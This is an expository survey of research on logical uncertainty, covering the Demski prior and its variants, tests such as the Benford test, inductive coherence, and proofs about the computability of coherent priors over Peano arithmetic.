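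Appel argues in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* that infinite lists prevent us from knowing in advance when our estimate will be accurate to within a chosen margin. If we draw a single program and ask whether it will ever print A, it may print other sentences for any length of time before printing A. Appel considers this a basic obstacle for any prior that gives infinite lists positive probability, and suggests doing without such lists. An agent could check many of a program's outputs and grow more confident in each new one as it appears, without ever assigning a positive probability to the whole list.

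### Predicting a biased coin

Demski tested whether the modified prior predicts observations as well as Solomonoff's, which it resembles. The test used a sequence of tosses of a coin that lands heads 30 per cent of the time, with a predicate P added to PA so that "n has P" means that toss n landed heads. A good prior should learn this frequency, but Demski at first argued that the modified prior would not.

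The argument compares two kinds of program. One kind uses its random bits to guess every toss, with heads 30 per cent of the time. The chance that its guesses match the first n results is typically about 2⁻⁰·⁸⁸ⁿ, which for a thousand tosses is about 10⁻²⁶⁵. The other kind prints nothing about the first thousand tosses and guesses only toss 1,001, and its guess does not depend on the frequency of heads. Specifying the number 1,001 takes about 20 bits, so this program's probability is around one in a million, apart from a fixed factor for the rest of the program.

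If the agent adds each observed toss to its axioms, the process discards every program that guessed wrong. After a thousand tosses, hardly any regular guessers are left, but all the silent programs remain. The silent programs then dominate the prediction for toss 1,001, even though the surviving regular guessers would have predicted it well.

A correction, *Modified Demski Prior Problem*, showed that the difficulty disappears if the agent conditions on the tosses in the usual Bayesian way. The process then builds complete theories without using the observations, and the agent keeps only the theories that match them. If a theory begins with a program that guesses only toss 1,001, later programs have to fill in the first thousand tosses, and their guesses must match the results too. Such a theory therefore loses probability at about the same rate as the others.

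*Strict Dominance for the Modified Demski Prior* argues that, with Bayesian conditioning, the modified prior gives every finite sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's prior gives it. This is because one program can imitate Solomonoff's random computer and print a sentence about P for each bit. If we measure the loss on a prediction by the negative logarithm of its probability, the modified prior's total loss exceeds Solomonoff's by at most a fixed amount, however long the sequence.

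The modified prior can also represent a hypothesis that Solomonoff's cannot. If the sentences of arithmetic are numbered, a program can print "the number of A has P if and only if A" for every such sentence A. The infinite list is consistent with PA and has positive probability. If the list is true, the sequence records a complete theory that contains PA. Even a program that uses coin tosses has probability 0 of printing such a theory, so Solomonoff's prior gives the hypothesis no weight.

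In mathematics, the agent's axioms often settle the sequence already, as PA settles the digits of π. *Strict Dominance for the Modified Demski Prior* conjectures that natural approximations will fail in such cases, even on fairly easy sequences, because programs again have an advantage if they make no predictions about the values the agent has already computed. It also conjectures that the agent can avoid this problem by conditioning on each theorem as it proves it, instead of starting with PA. This remedy resembles the reply to Christiano's paradox of ignorance.

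*Embedded Agency* gives a less hopeful assessment of this approach, arguing that a Bayesian prior on mathematics, updated on whatever one proves, does not capture mathematical intuition very well unless one restricts the domain and chooses a sensible prior. An agent might do well on the digits of π with a prior designed for digit sequences, but choosing that prior already requires mathematical judgement about which patterns to expect.

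## Patterns that neutral priors miss, 2013 to 2016

Mathematicians often rely on frequencies when they have no proof. For example, they might give a remote digit of π a 1/10 probability of being a 7. An agent that reasons this way has to find the frequency and then apply it to a new case. Between 2013 and 2016, MIRI researchers and their collaborators devised tests of both steps, and the priors described so far do badly on them.

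### Ninety per cent of 10^100 sentences

The participants in the December 2013 workshop wanted a prior to be fast, to approach a coherent limit and to give no consistent sentence too little probability. Hahn's note on the workshop lists a fourth, statistical property. If an agent conditions on the statement that 90 per cent of the sentences φ(0), φ(1), …, φ(N) are true, it should give each one a probability of about 0.9, unless coherence requires a different value. The participants spent most of their discussion making this requirement precise.

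Christiano noticed that the Demski prior, which builds a theory from random sentences and draws short ones more often, does not meet this condition. Let Q be a new predicate that appears in none of the axioms, so that "1 has Q", "2 has Q" and so on are logically unrelated. If we add the statement that exactly 90 per cent of the numbers from 1 to 10^100 have Q, then exactly 10^99 of them do not.

When the process first draws a sentence about one of these numbers, either answer fits the statistic, so a fair coin toss decides it. The same is true for a great many of the numbers that follow. About half of the tosses produce an exception, so the process uses up its 10^99 exceptions after settling about 2 × 10^99 numbers. The remaining 8 × 10^99 numbers must then all have Q.

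If the process reached the numbers in random order, this would do no harm. A given number would be among the coin tosses with probability 0.2 and among the forced cases with probability 0.8, so its probability of having Q would be

$$0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.8 \times 1 = 0.9.$$

But the process draws short sentences first, and "7 has Q" is far shorter than a sentence about a typical number in this range, which has about a hundred digits. The process therefore almost always settles "7 has Q" while it is still deciding sentences by coin toss, so the probability of "7 has Q" stays at about 0.5.

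The same problem arises for large numbers with short descriptions. Fallenstein, in *Results from MIRI's December Workshop*, gives the example of multiplying 7^(7^(7^7)) by π, rounding down and keeping the last hundred digits. Nothing connects the result with Q, yet the prior again gives a probability of about 0.5. For a thousand such numbers, that implies about 500 expected exceptions, whereas the statistic suggests 100.

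Equal weights on worlds give the right answer here. If exactly nine of ten sentences are true, there are ten possible worlds, one for each sentence that could be false. Each sentence is true in nine of them, so its probability is 9/10. The Demski process instead gives a probability of 1/2 to the first sentence it settles, 3/4 to the second and 7/8 to the third. The error comes from the preference for short sentences, which helped with learning general laws.

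### Whether proper conditioning helps

One reader of Fallenstein's post thought Hahn had conditioned incorrectly. In this reader's view, adding the statistic to the axioms changes how the process runs, whereas a Bayesian would run the process without it and then discard the theories in which the statistic is false. In the reader's example, a fair coin flip decides whether each of three sentences, a, b and c, is true. If we keep only the worlds in which exactly one is true, each sentence has probability 1/3.

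Hahn replied that the statistic is itself one of the sentences that the process can draw. Call it q, and suppose that a and q are short while b and c are long, so that the process settles them in the order a, q, b, c. It makes a true with probability 1/2. Whichever way that goes, q is still undecided, so q is true with probability 1/2 as well. If a and q are both true, b and c must be false. If a is false and q is true, a coin toss decides which of b and c is true. The two cases are equally likely, so

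$$P(a \mid q) = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad P(b \mid q) = P(c \mid q) = \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

The bias towards short sentences therefore remains after proper conditioning if the process usually settles q before most of the instances. This happens in the large example because q is short and most numbers up to 10^100 are long when written out.

Demski objected that the argument leaves out theories in which Q follows a rule. For example, the process might first draw "a number has Q exactly when it is not divisible by 10", and learning the statistic makes this theory more probable. Such theories could raise the probabilities of individual instances, so 0.5 is only a rough estimate. But another participant asked about a sequence that is 90 per cent true but follows no simple rule, and a defender of the prior conceded that instances with simple descriptions might still end up closer to 0.5.

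Hahn distinguished generalization, which infers a frequency from cases, from "specialization", which applies a frequency to a case. Hahn thought most proposals of the time could generalize but had trouble specializing, especially when a sentence belongs to several sequences with different frequencies. The random-worlds method, by contrast, specializes easily but cannot learn a frequency from a sample. Another commenter suggested repairing the Demski prior by drawing uniformly from a finite pool. This gives a probability of 0.9 but removes the preference for simple theories, which someone replied was the whole point of the prior.

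### Three ideas from the workshop

With Christiano's weighted entropy, the agent chooses the coherent probabilities that maximise

$$-\sum_{\varphi} \mu(\varphi)\, P(\varphi) \log P(\varphi),$$

where φ ranges over the pool and μ(φ) halves with every extra symbol. Hahn recommends this for its computability, and it doesn't cure the bias by itself. Suppose one of ten unrelated sentences is three symbols shorter than the others, so that it weighs eight times as much, and exactly nine of the ten are true. Their probabilities must add up to 9. If the pool contains only these sentences and their negations, with a negation weighing the same as its sentence, the maximum gives the short sentence about 0.58 and each of the others about 0.935. Keeping the short sentence near 1/2 earns more weighted entropy, so the long ones do most of the adjusting.

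Hahn thought the most promising idea was to change the statistic and have the agent condition on the claim that a sentence drawn at random according to μ is true with probability 90 per cent. If the agent also uses the weighted entropy in the example with ten sentences, each sentence's weight multiplies both the entropy it contributes and its share of the constraint, so the weights cancel and every sentence gets probability 0.9. However, the language has no symbol for μ, so this approach requires adding new symbols and extending the rules of coherence to cover them. An agent that has learned the ordinary statistic also doesn't automatically know the weighted one.

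The last idea uses compression. If 90 per cent of a long list of sentences are true, about 0.47 bits per sentence is enough to record which ones, so a shorter list of other sentences could determine them all. A process that drew sentences in groups, or favoured sentences that settle many others, might then get the frequencies right on its own. Hahn considered this idea less promising, and did not present any of the three as a complete proposal.

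### First digits of enormous numbers

In the workshop's example, the agent already knows the frequency. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test*, require a program to find it. They use a sequence of numbers that grows extremely fast:

$$3 \uparrow^1 k = 3^k, \qquad 3 \uparrow^n 1 = 3, \qquad 3 \uparrow^n k = 3 \uparrow^{n-1} \bigl( 3 \uparrow^n (k-1) \bigr).$$

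The first number, 3 ↑¹ 3, is 27. The second is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below, and probably no one will ever know its first digit.

The number 3 ↑³ 3 is a power of 3, and the first digits of powers of 3 follow Benford's law, which gives the digit d a share of log₁₀(1 + 1/d). For the digit 1 this is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301. A number starts with 1 when the fractional part of its base-10 logarithm is below log₁₀ 2, and for the powers of 3 these fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1. Six of the first twenty powers of 3 start with a 1. Someone who has to bet quickly on "3 ↑³ 3 starts with a 1" should therefore give it a probability of about 0.301.

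If the agent has proved nothing relevant, a neutral prior gives probability 1/2 to the sentence that a number's first digit is 1. Once the agent has proved that the first digit is exactly one of 1 to 9, the probability becomes 1/9. Suppose that 30.1 per cent of such sentences are true and that the agent's loss is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. An agent that assigns 0.301 loses 0.88 bits per sentence on average, compared with 1 bit for 1/2 and 1.07 bits for 1/9. The maximum entropy agent therefore does worse on these sentences after proving relevant theorems than it did before.

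A program passes the Benford test if its probabilities for "3 ↑ⁿ 3 starts with a 1" approach log₁₀ 2 as n grows and it answers within a time limit. The limit can be enormous, but it grows only about as fast as 3 ↑ᵏ N for some fixed k, where N is the sentence's position in a list of all sentences. Once n is well above k, the program does not have time to compute the number, even though it gets more time for later sentences.

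### Patterns that no quick rule can improve on

A program could pass the original test by storing 0.301 and printing it. The generalised test prevents this by requiring the right frequency for every sequence that looks like tosses of a biased coin.

A frequency is a good guide only if no quick rule picks out cases where the frequency differs. Garrabrant's first version of the test, in the series *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, used Ackermann numbers, another fast-growing sequence. When n is a power of 10, the nth Ackermann number is too, so its first digit is 1. A good program should therefore assign probability 1 to a first digit of 1 for those values of n, and about 0.301 for the others.

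Garrabrant and colleagues call a set of sentences an irreducible pattern with probability p if it has no such exploitable parts. The set must be infinite, a program must be able to recognise its members quickly, and ZFC (ZF with the axiom of choice) must prove or refute each of them. Now let W be any program of K(W) bits that quickly selects some of the sentences, and let r be the share of truths among the first m it selects. There must be a constant c such that, for every W and every m from 3 up for which W selects that many,

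$$|r - p| < \frac{c\, K(W) \sqrt{\log \log m}}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

The bound is looser for longer programs because there are more of them, and some will select an unusual set of sentences by luck. Apart from the factor c K(W), the bound is about 0.044 for a thousand sentences and 0.0016 for a million. It shrinks just slowly enough that if independent coin tosses with probability p decided which sentences were true, the set would be an irreducible pattern with probability 1. The Ackermann sentences do not form a single irreducible pattern, because a short program can select the powers of 10, for which all the sentences are true.

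### How the program finds the frequency

To judge sentence number N, the program of Garrabrant and colleagues looks for a reference class, a group of similar sentences whose frequency of truth it can use. It tests each candidate probability P, from the list 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, 1, against pairs of short programs, X and Y, that both accept the sentence. X represents a proposed reference class, and Y represents a challenge to it, a subset on which the frequency might be different.

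For each pair, it goes through the sentences that both X and Y accept, checks whether ZFC proves or refutes them, and stops at the first one it cannot settle in time. If it has settled S sentences and a share F of them are true, the pair's score is the larger of

$$K(X) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{|F - P| \sqrt{S}}{K(Y) \sqrt{\log \log S}}.$$

A low score means the class is simple and its frequency is close to P. For each challenge Y, the program picks the class X with the lowest score. It then chooses the P that makes the highest of these scores, across all challenges, as low as possible.

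Suppose the sentence belongs to an irreducible pattern with probability p, and a program Z recognises the pattern. If P is close to p, Z is a good reference class against every challenge, because no short program can select members of the pattern that are true with a frequency very different from p. The score therefore stays below a fixed number C.

If P is not close to p, Z can serve as the challenge. Only finitely many classes X are simple enough to score below C. Among the sentences that such a class shares with Z, the frequency approaches p, so a gap remains between F and P as √S grows. With P = 1/2 and F = 0.301, the second expression is about 13/K(Z) for ten thousand settled sentences and about 123/K(Z) for a million. Eventually every bad candidate scores above C, and the program has to choose a P close to p.

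### What the proof assumes

The theorem covers every irreducible pattern, but nobody has proved that the Benford sentences form one. The first digits of these powers of 3 might not follow Benford's law, or a fast program might predict some of them. Garrabrant and colleagues don't consider the missing proof important, since any other fast-growing sequence that follows the law could replace these powers of 3.

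The requirement that every sentence be provable or refutable matters more, because the program stops counting at the first sentence it cannot settle. A single independent sentence in a reference class would permanently stop the count for that class. *Benford Test with Gaps* later added undecidable sentences to the pattern. Its author knew of no program that passes the new test and proved that no program can pass a stronger version.

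The proof also doesn't show how soon the probabilities become good. For the millionth sentence, the bound on the running time allows for about 10²⁴ simulations of other programs. The difficulty is even greater than that suggests, because the program learns about this sequence from its settled members. On any real computer, these would be only the sentences about 27 and 7,625,597,484,987, neither of which starts with a 1.

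### Why a coherent limit is not enough

Every sentence in an irreducible pattern has a proof or a refutation, so a coherent limit gives it probability 1 or 0. Two approximations can therefore have the same limit even if one gives all unsettled Benford sentences probability 0.301 and the other gives them 0.99, so convergence alone is no reason to prefer the first.

Passing the Benford test doesn't make a program coherent. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, in the version by Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), adds more and more double negations to a sentence, which never change its truth value. The program's probabilities for the resulting sentences approach 1 if the original is provable and 0 if it is refutable. If it is independent, it is unclear whether they converge at all. The paper leaves open whether any program can pass the generalised test and also converge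 to coherent probabilities.

A post in the same series, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty Connection to Random Logical Extensions*, suggested that the approximations themselves should respect relations between sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues developed this idea in *Inductive Coherence*. Let Mₙ(A) be the probability of A at stage n of an approximation, and call a sequence of sentences quickly computable if a program can print the nth one in a time polynomial in n. The approximation is inductively coherent if it meets three conditions:

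1. The probability Mₙ(0 = 1) approaches 0.
2. If A₁, A₂, A₃, … is quickly computable and each sentence provably implies the next, Mₙ(Aₙ) converges.
3. If three sequences are quickly computable and, for every n, the axioms prove that exactly one of Aₙ, Bₙ and Cₙ is true, then Mₙ(Aₙ) + Mₙ(Bₙ) + Mₙ(Cₙ) approaches 1.

The last condition addresses Keynes's objection at finite stages. Kosoy's coin-flip prior violates it because, at every depth, it gives three mutually exclusive sentences that are too long for the search a total probability of 3/2. An inductively coherent approximation may also give such triples too much probability at first, but the total must approach 1 along any quickly computable sequence of them. This holds even if the proofs that the sentences exclude each other grow far too fast for the approximation to find them in time.

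The same condition implies other relations. Suppose that Aₙ and Bₙ are provably equivalent for every n. Exactly one of Aₙ, "not Aₙ" and "0 = 1" is true, and the same holds for Bₙ, "not Aₙ" and "0 = 1". The total probability of each triple approaches 1, so subtracting one total from the other shows that Mₙ(Aₙ) − Mₙ(Bₙ) approaches 0. The argument extends to any fixed number of exclusive alternatives, such as the ten possible values of a digit. In a quickly computable sequence of mutually exclusive sentences, the probability of the nth sentence at stage n must approach 0. Because a sequence can repeat one sentence forever, the three conditions also imply coherence in the limit.

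The modified Demski prior has an approximation that meets all three. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty The Modified Demski Prior is Uniformly Coherent*, which uses an older name for the property, credits the proof mainly to Fallenstein. Besides searching for contradictions, the approximation's consistency check must also reject a set of sentences if adding A and adding "not A" would each lead to a short contradiction. Without this rule, the check might accept a set to which neither can be added, and their probabilities would add up to less than 1.

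### Sums without frequencies

Garrabrant and colleagues admit that inductive coherence does not determine what probabilities to assign to the possible values of the 10^100th digit of π. The probabilities of the ten possible digits must approach a total of 1 along a suitable sequence of positions, but they need not each approach 1/10. For the Benford sentences, giving each of the nine possible first digits probability 1/9 satisfies the requirement as well as following Benford's law does.

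Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that was considering support for MIRI, collected expert opinions of the paper in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). One reviewer pointed out that the running time is doubly exponential in the stage number n. For example, 2^(2ⁿ) has 309 digits when n is 10. The same reviewer suspected that no program can determine how close an early estimate is to its limit. If so, someone who has to decide soon would have little reason to trust the estimate. Another reviewer observed that the definition allows an approximation to assign probability 1 to a sentence that has not been proved, as long as more computation would correct it.

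In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) replied that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms and that a doubly exponential method was progress over uncomputable ones. Soares agreed that the paper lacked natural examples and was not very compelling alone. It was interesting because of how it related to work on learning frequencies. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) had treated respecting logical relations and learning frequencies as separate problems, each with its own solution. Soares was surprised that the simple brute-force methods for the two did not fit together. Attempts to combine their advantages led to the logical induction criterion, which *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes.

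## What a computer can and cannot compute, 1982 to 2026

An approximation can be inductively coherent and converge to a coherent prior over the sentences of PA, but no program can determine in general how close its early estimates are to their limits. This is true of every coherent prior, whether it treats sentences evenly or favours short ones. If the prior also satisfies the Gaifman condition, no algorithm can even approximate it.

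### Levels of computability

In papers from 1956 onward, the philosopher Hilary Putnam required that a logic of inductive reasoning have a language rich enough for science and probabilities accessible enough to use in designing a "learning machine". Mercier and colleagues ask how far a logic can meet both requirements once its language includes arithmetic. They measure accessibility by levels from the theory of computation. The table illustrates these levels for a sentence A.

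| Level | What a program can produce | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | The value, to any accuracy we ask for | The share of ten-object worlds in which A is true |
| Approached from below | Estimates that never fall and tend to the value | 1 if PA proves A, otherwise 0 |
| Approached from above | Estimates that never rise and tend to the value | 1 if PA does not refute A, otherwise 0 |
| Limit computable | Estimates that may rise and fall but tend to the value | The probability of A under the Demski prior |
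| Definable in arithmetic | Perhaps no useful estimates, but a formula fixes the value | 1 if a given program stops on every input, otherwise 0 |

A program can estimate whether PA proves A by starting at 0 and switching to 1 if it finds a proof. An estimate of 1 is final, while an estimate of 0 may still change. For a value that is only limit computable, we may never know that an estimate is final, or even whether it is too high or too low. If a program can approach a value from both above and below, the value is computable, because we can wait until the two estimates are as close as we need.

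### Why the Gaifman condition leads to truth

The Gaifman condition requires the probability of "some number has φ" to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability of "one of the first n numbers has φ". Gaifman and Snir (1982) also assumed that the agent is certain of every arithmetical truth, and noted that no formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities. Mercier and colleagues prove that the assumption is unnecessary, because any prior that is coherent over PA and satisfies the Gaifman condition gives probability 1 to every sentence true of the ordinary numbers and 0 to every false one.

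The proof adds quantifiers one at a time. PA can settle a sentence such as "some number below 100 encodes a proof of 0 = 1" by calculation, so coherence gives it the right value. Without the bound, the sentence becomes "some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1". If PA is consistent, this sentence is false but PA cannot refute it, and coherence alone would permit a probability of 1/2. The Gaifman condition requires its probability to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that some number from 0 to n encodes such a proof. PA refutes each of these bounded claims, so they all have probability 0. The limit is therefore 0 too, and the agent must be certain that PA is consistent.

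The same reasoning works at every later step. Suppose we already know that each of the sentences ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2), … has probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. If "some number has ψ" is true, then some ψ(k) has probability 1, and so does every disjunction that includes it. If "some number has ψ" is false, every instance has probability 0, and

$$P(\psi(0) \vee \cdots \vee \psi(n)) \;\le\; P(\psi(0)) + \cdots + P(\psi(n)) = 0$$

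for every n. The limit is therefore 1 in the true case and 0 in the false case. "Every number has ψ" is the negation of "some number lacks ψ", so its probability is right too. Every sentence is equivalent to one with all its quantifiers at the front, and we can reach any such sentence in finitely many steps.

Tarski's theorem implies that no formula can define this prior. Suppose some formula T were true of exactly those numbers that encode true sentences. We could then use Gödel's technique for self-reference to construct a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to "T is not true of the number that encodes L". L would be true exactly when it was not true, so no such T exists. If a formula defined the prior P, then "P(A) = 1" would be such a T, because it would hold for exactly the true sentences A.

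The prior therefore lies above every level in the table. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that always answers correctly whether a program eventually stops. Even if we had one, plus a second for programs that use the first, and so on for any finite number of steps, we could not compute the prior. This applies to the prior of Hutter and colleagues once the agent accepts PA, because that prior satisfies the Gaifman condition.

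### Gaifman and Snir's way round

Gaifman and Snir wanted to describe learning about the world, so they added empirical predicates, such as "toss n lands heads", to the language of arithmetic and left the agent uncertain only about these. They called a prior definable if a formula defines its values on quantifier-free sentences about the empirical predicates. For example, "toss 3 lands heads and toss 8 does not" has probability 1/4 for a fair coin. These values determine all the others, so it seems reasonable to judge the prior by them.

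Mercier and colleagues object that this removes the reason for including arithmetic. The sentences that count towards definability contain nothing from arithmetic except names for numbers. This excludes mixed sentences such as "A, or toss 0 lands heads", where A is any sentence of arithmetic. With a fair coin, this sentence has probability 1 if A is true and 1/2 if A is false. Anyone who could compute the probabilities of all such mixed sentences could therefore find out which sentences of arithmetic are true. The probabilities for plain coin tosses do determine those of the mixed sentences, but only through limits that nobody can compute.

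A compromise is possible. For any fixed number of alternations between "for all" and "there is", some formula defines truth for sentences with at most that many alternations, so a definable prior could be extended to those sentences. But a computable prior of this kind could cover only sentences with bounded quantifiers, such as "some number below 100 …", a restriction that Mercier and colleagues reject as draconian.

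Gaifman and Snir's definition is defensible for someone who wants to learn about coins and can take the mathematics as known. But it doesn't help with undecided mathematical sentences, because it assumes an agent who already knows which of them are true.

### A limit computable prior

Deleting the Gaifman condition from Gaifman and Snir's rules would change nothing. They define coherence in terms of truth in models whose only objects are the ordinary numbers, all of which have names, so the condition follows from the other rules. Mercier and colleagues think it is natural to consider only such models. If we observe swans one after another, "all swans are white" seems to mean that the first is white, the second is white, and so on. To avoid the condition, we have to base coherence on provability in PA, which admits nonstandard models.

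A limit computable prior then exists. Mercier and colleagues build it from an observation by the logician Solomon Feferman, who showed in 1960 that formulas of arithmetic can define complete theories that contain PA. The construction has three steps:

1. List all sentences in a fixed order.
2. Go down the list and accept each sentence, unless PA and the sentences accepted so far refute it. In that case, accept its negation.
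3. Give every accepted sentence probability 1 and every other sentence probability 0.

The accepted sentences form a complete, consistent theory that contains PA, so the probabilities are coherent. No program can carry out the second step exactly, because the search for a refutation never ends if the sentence has none. But a program can instead limit the search to refutations of at most t symbols, then start again from the top of the list with a larger t.

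The program's decision about the first sentence can change at most once, from accepting it to rejecting it. While that decision stands, the decision about the second sentence can also change only once, and so on down the list. If we write 0 for "accept" and 1 for "reject", the first k decisions form a binary number that can only go up. They therefore change at most 2ᵏ − 1 times (1,023 times for the first ten sentences) and then stay fixed, but a user who has seen 40 changes cannot tell whether more will follow.

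An agent with this prior is certain about everything, so it cannot learn. Mercier and colleagues therefore mix several such priors. For example, we can build one theory from PA and "toss 0 lands heads" and another from PA and "toss 0 lands tails", and give each a weight of 1/2. If the agent sees heads, it discards the second theory. The agent's conditional probabilities are ratios of limit computable numbers, so they are limit computable too.

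The mixture proves that such priors exist, but it would be a strange choice. With two theories, every sentence has probability 0, 1/2 or 1, and after a single toss the agent is certain about all later tosses. The agent's probabilities for independent sentences also depend on the order of the list. If "PA is inconsistent" comes first, both theories may contain it, in which case the agent will be certain that PA is inconsistent.

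The Demski prior is also limit computable, and it behaves much better because it gives every consistent sentence a positive probability. With a halting oracle, we could carry out each consistency check in its construction by asking whether a search for a contradiction ever stops. We could then follow all possible series of draws until those that had settled A accounted for 99 per cent of the probability, which would give P(A) to within 1 per cent. The values computable with a halting oracle are exactly the limit computable ones. Fallenstein and Kosoy's coin-flip prior would be limit computable too if its probabilities converge.

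### Why no coherent prior is computable

If a program could compute a coherent prior P over PA to any accuracy, we could use it to build a complete theory. Let A₁ be the first sentence on the list. P(A₁) and P(¬A₁) add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. We compute both to within 1/8 and choose the sentence with the higher estimate, calling it B₁. Its estimate is at least 3/8, so its true probability is at least 1/4.

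For the second sentence, coherence gives

$$P(B_1 \wedge A_2) + P(B_1 \wedge \neg A_2) = P(B_1) > 0,$$

so at least one of the probabilities on the left is positive. We compute both more and more accurately until one is clearly above 0, and choose A₂ or ¬A₂ accordingly. We never have to recognise that a probability is exactly 0, which no finite accuracy could establish. The later sentences work the same way.

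After n steps, the conjunction of our choices has positive probability. PA cannot refute it, because a refutable sentence has probability 0. The choices are therefore consistent with PA, and for every sentence they include either it or its negation. So P cannot be computable, because otherwise a program would have produced a complete, consistent extension of PA, which Rosser's stronger form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

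No program can produce rising lower bounds that converge to the probabilities in a coherent prior over PA. Suppose one did, and had established that P(A) is at least 0.30 and P(¬A) at least 0.69. The two must add up to 1, so P(A) would lie between 0.30 and 0.31. This gap would close as the bounds improved, making the prior computable, which no coherent prior over PA is. The same argument rules out falling upper bounds. Limit computability is therefore the lowest level possible for a coherent prior over PA, and the Demski prior is at that level.

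Mercier and colleagues consider a limit computable prior useless in practice. They accept that statisticians also rely on results about limits, but statisticians usually know something about the rate of convergence. For instance, the share of heads in 10,000 tosses of a fair coin is within 0.01 of 1/2 about 95 per cent of the time. No program can supply such a guaranteed bound for every sentence under a coherent prior, because the bounds would make the prior computable. Mercier and colleagues conclude that limit computable probabilities are as useless to us as undefinable ones. That seems too harsh, since the early estimates of a limit computable prior can still have merits such as inductive coherence, while an undefinable prior offers no procedure to run.

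Another idea is to start from pure logic, without the axioms of arithmetic, and let the agent condition on the axioms later. Computable priors that are coherent for pure logic do exist, and the zero-one law provides one. But they all give arithmetic probability 0. Raphael Robinson found a short list of axioms to which Rosser's version of Gödel's theorem already applies, and we can join them into one sentence, F. If a computable prior gave F a positive probability, then

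$$P(A \mid F) = \frac{P(A \wedge F)}{P(F)}$$

would also be computable and would be coherent over F. We could then read off a complete extension of F, which is impossible. The zero-one law's prior gave the axioms of arithmetic probability 0, and it now turns out that every computable prior of this kind has to. *Embedded Agency* traces a wider problem to the same source, warning of "pathological behavior" when an agent with a computable prior conditions on more and more mathematical truths.

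### Believing true laws

A prior that meets the full Gaifman condition cannot be computed, so we might keep only the part of the condition that matters most for learning laws. That part covers Π1 sentences, such as "PA is consistent", which claim that every number passes some test that a program can carry out. We could require an agent's probability for every true Π1 sentence to approach 1.

The next kind up is the Π2 sentence, which has the form "for every x there is a y that passes some test together with x." "Above every number there is a prime" is a Π2 sentence that PA proves. Goodstein's theorem is also a Π2 sentence. It states that certain sequences of numbers, most of which grow enormous, all eventually reach 0. It is true, but Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that PA cannot prove it. If a Π2 sentence is false, there is an x for which the search for y never ends. Such an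 x is harder to check than a counterexample to a Π1 sentence, because running the search for any finite time doesn't show that it will never end.

At a workshop in July 2013, Will Sawin and Abram Demski found that the modest requirement has a drawback. Suppose a computable process produces probabilities that converge, and its probability for every true Π1 sentence approaches 1. Then, given some mild coherence conditions, there are short true Π2 sentences whose limiting probabilities are as low as we like. MIRI released their report, *Computable probability distributions which converge …*, in December 2014. In the comments on *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, Demski described the result as a limit of exactly 0 for some true Π2 sentences.

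One can prove this with a sentence about the process itself. Let Pₙ(A) be the probability of A at stage n. Self-reference gives a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to the following:

*For every k ≥ 1, there is a stage n after k at which Pₙ(G) < 1/k.*

G is a Π2 sentence, because a program can calculate Pₙ(G) and compare it with 1/k. Suppose G is false. Then for some k, Pₙ(G) is at least 1/k at every stage after k. With that k filled in, this claim is a true Π1 sentence, so its probability approaches 1. The claim contradicts G, so the probability of G must approach 0. But this is impossible, because the probability of G never falls below 1/k after stage k. So G is true, which means that for every k, the probability of G drops below 1/k at some stage after k. Since the probabilities converge, their limit is 0.

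This argument's only coherence assumption is that the limiting probabilities of two contradictory sentences add up to at most 1. G isn't especially long, because most of it describes the program that produces the probabilities. In the limit, the agent is certain that G is false, and conditioning on further evidence could not change this.

Garrabrant and colleagues report in *Logical Induction* that no computable process can both converge to a coherent prior and come to believe every true Π1 sentence. To see why, let the process also give a verdict on each sentence. The verdict starts as "no", changes to "yes" when the sentence's probability rises above 2/3, and changes back when it falls below 1/3. Because the probability converges, it can swing between these levels only finitely often, so every verdict eventually settles. Now let L be a sentence equivalent to "the verdict on L is 'no' from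 some stage on".

If the verdict settles on "no", then for some m the sentence "the verdict is 'no' at every stage after m" is true. This sentence is Π1, so the agent comes to believe it, and it implies L. Coherence then makes the probability of L approach 1, which changes the verdict to "yes". If the verdict settles on "yes", the corresponding Π1 sentence implies that L is false, so the probability of L approaches 0 and the verdict changes to "no". The verdict therefore cannot settle on either answer, so no such process exists.

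A computable process with a coherent limit must therefore give some true Π1 sentence a limiting probability below 1. The Demski prior gives "PA is consistent" a probability below 1, since it gives the negation a positive probability. Kosoy had guessed that the coin-flip prior's probability for a law would converge to 1 whenever PA can prove every instance of the law. Every true Π1 sentence is a law of this kind, so either the guess is wrong or the coin-flip probabilities do not converge to a coherent limit.

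### Completing PA with coin tosses

With a computable coherent prior, we could write a program that uses coin tosses to produce a complete theory containing PA with probability 1. The program would decide each sentence at random, using the probabilities that the prior assigns. No such program exists, but we might accept one that usually fails but sometimes succeeds.

Coin tosses do help with some tasks that no program can do. One is to produce, for each length n, a string of n bits that no program of less than n/2 bits can print. No program can do this for every n, because for large n the program and the number n together would make a program of less than n/2 bits that prints the string. Tossing a coin n times almost always works. For example, there are fewer than 2⁵⁰⁰ programs of less than 500 bits, so the chance that one of them prints a given random string of 1,000 bits is below 2⁻⁵⁰⁰.

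Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved in 1972 that even a program that uses coin tosses has probability 0 of producing a complete, consistent extension of PA. In *Deep $\Pi^0_1$ Classes*, Bienvenu and Porter (2014) show that the probability that a program's first n answers are the beginning of any such extension falls to 0 as n grows, and that one can compute a bound on how fast it falls. They attribute the difficulty to the amount of structure in these extensions. An answer to one sentence restricts the answers to many others, and the program cannot work out all these restrictions in time.

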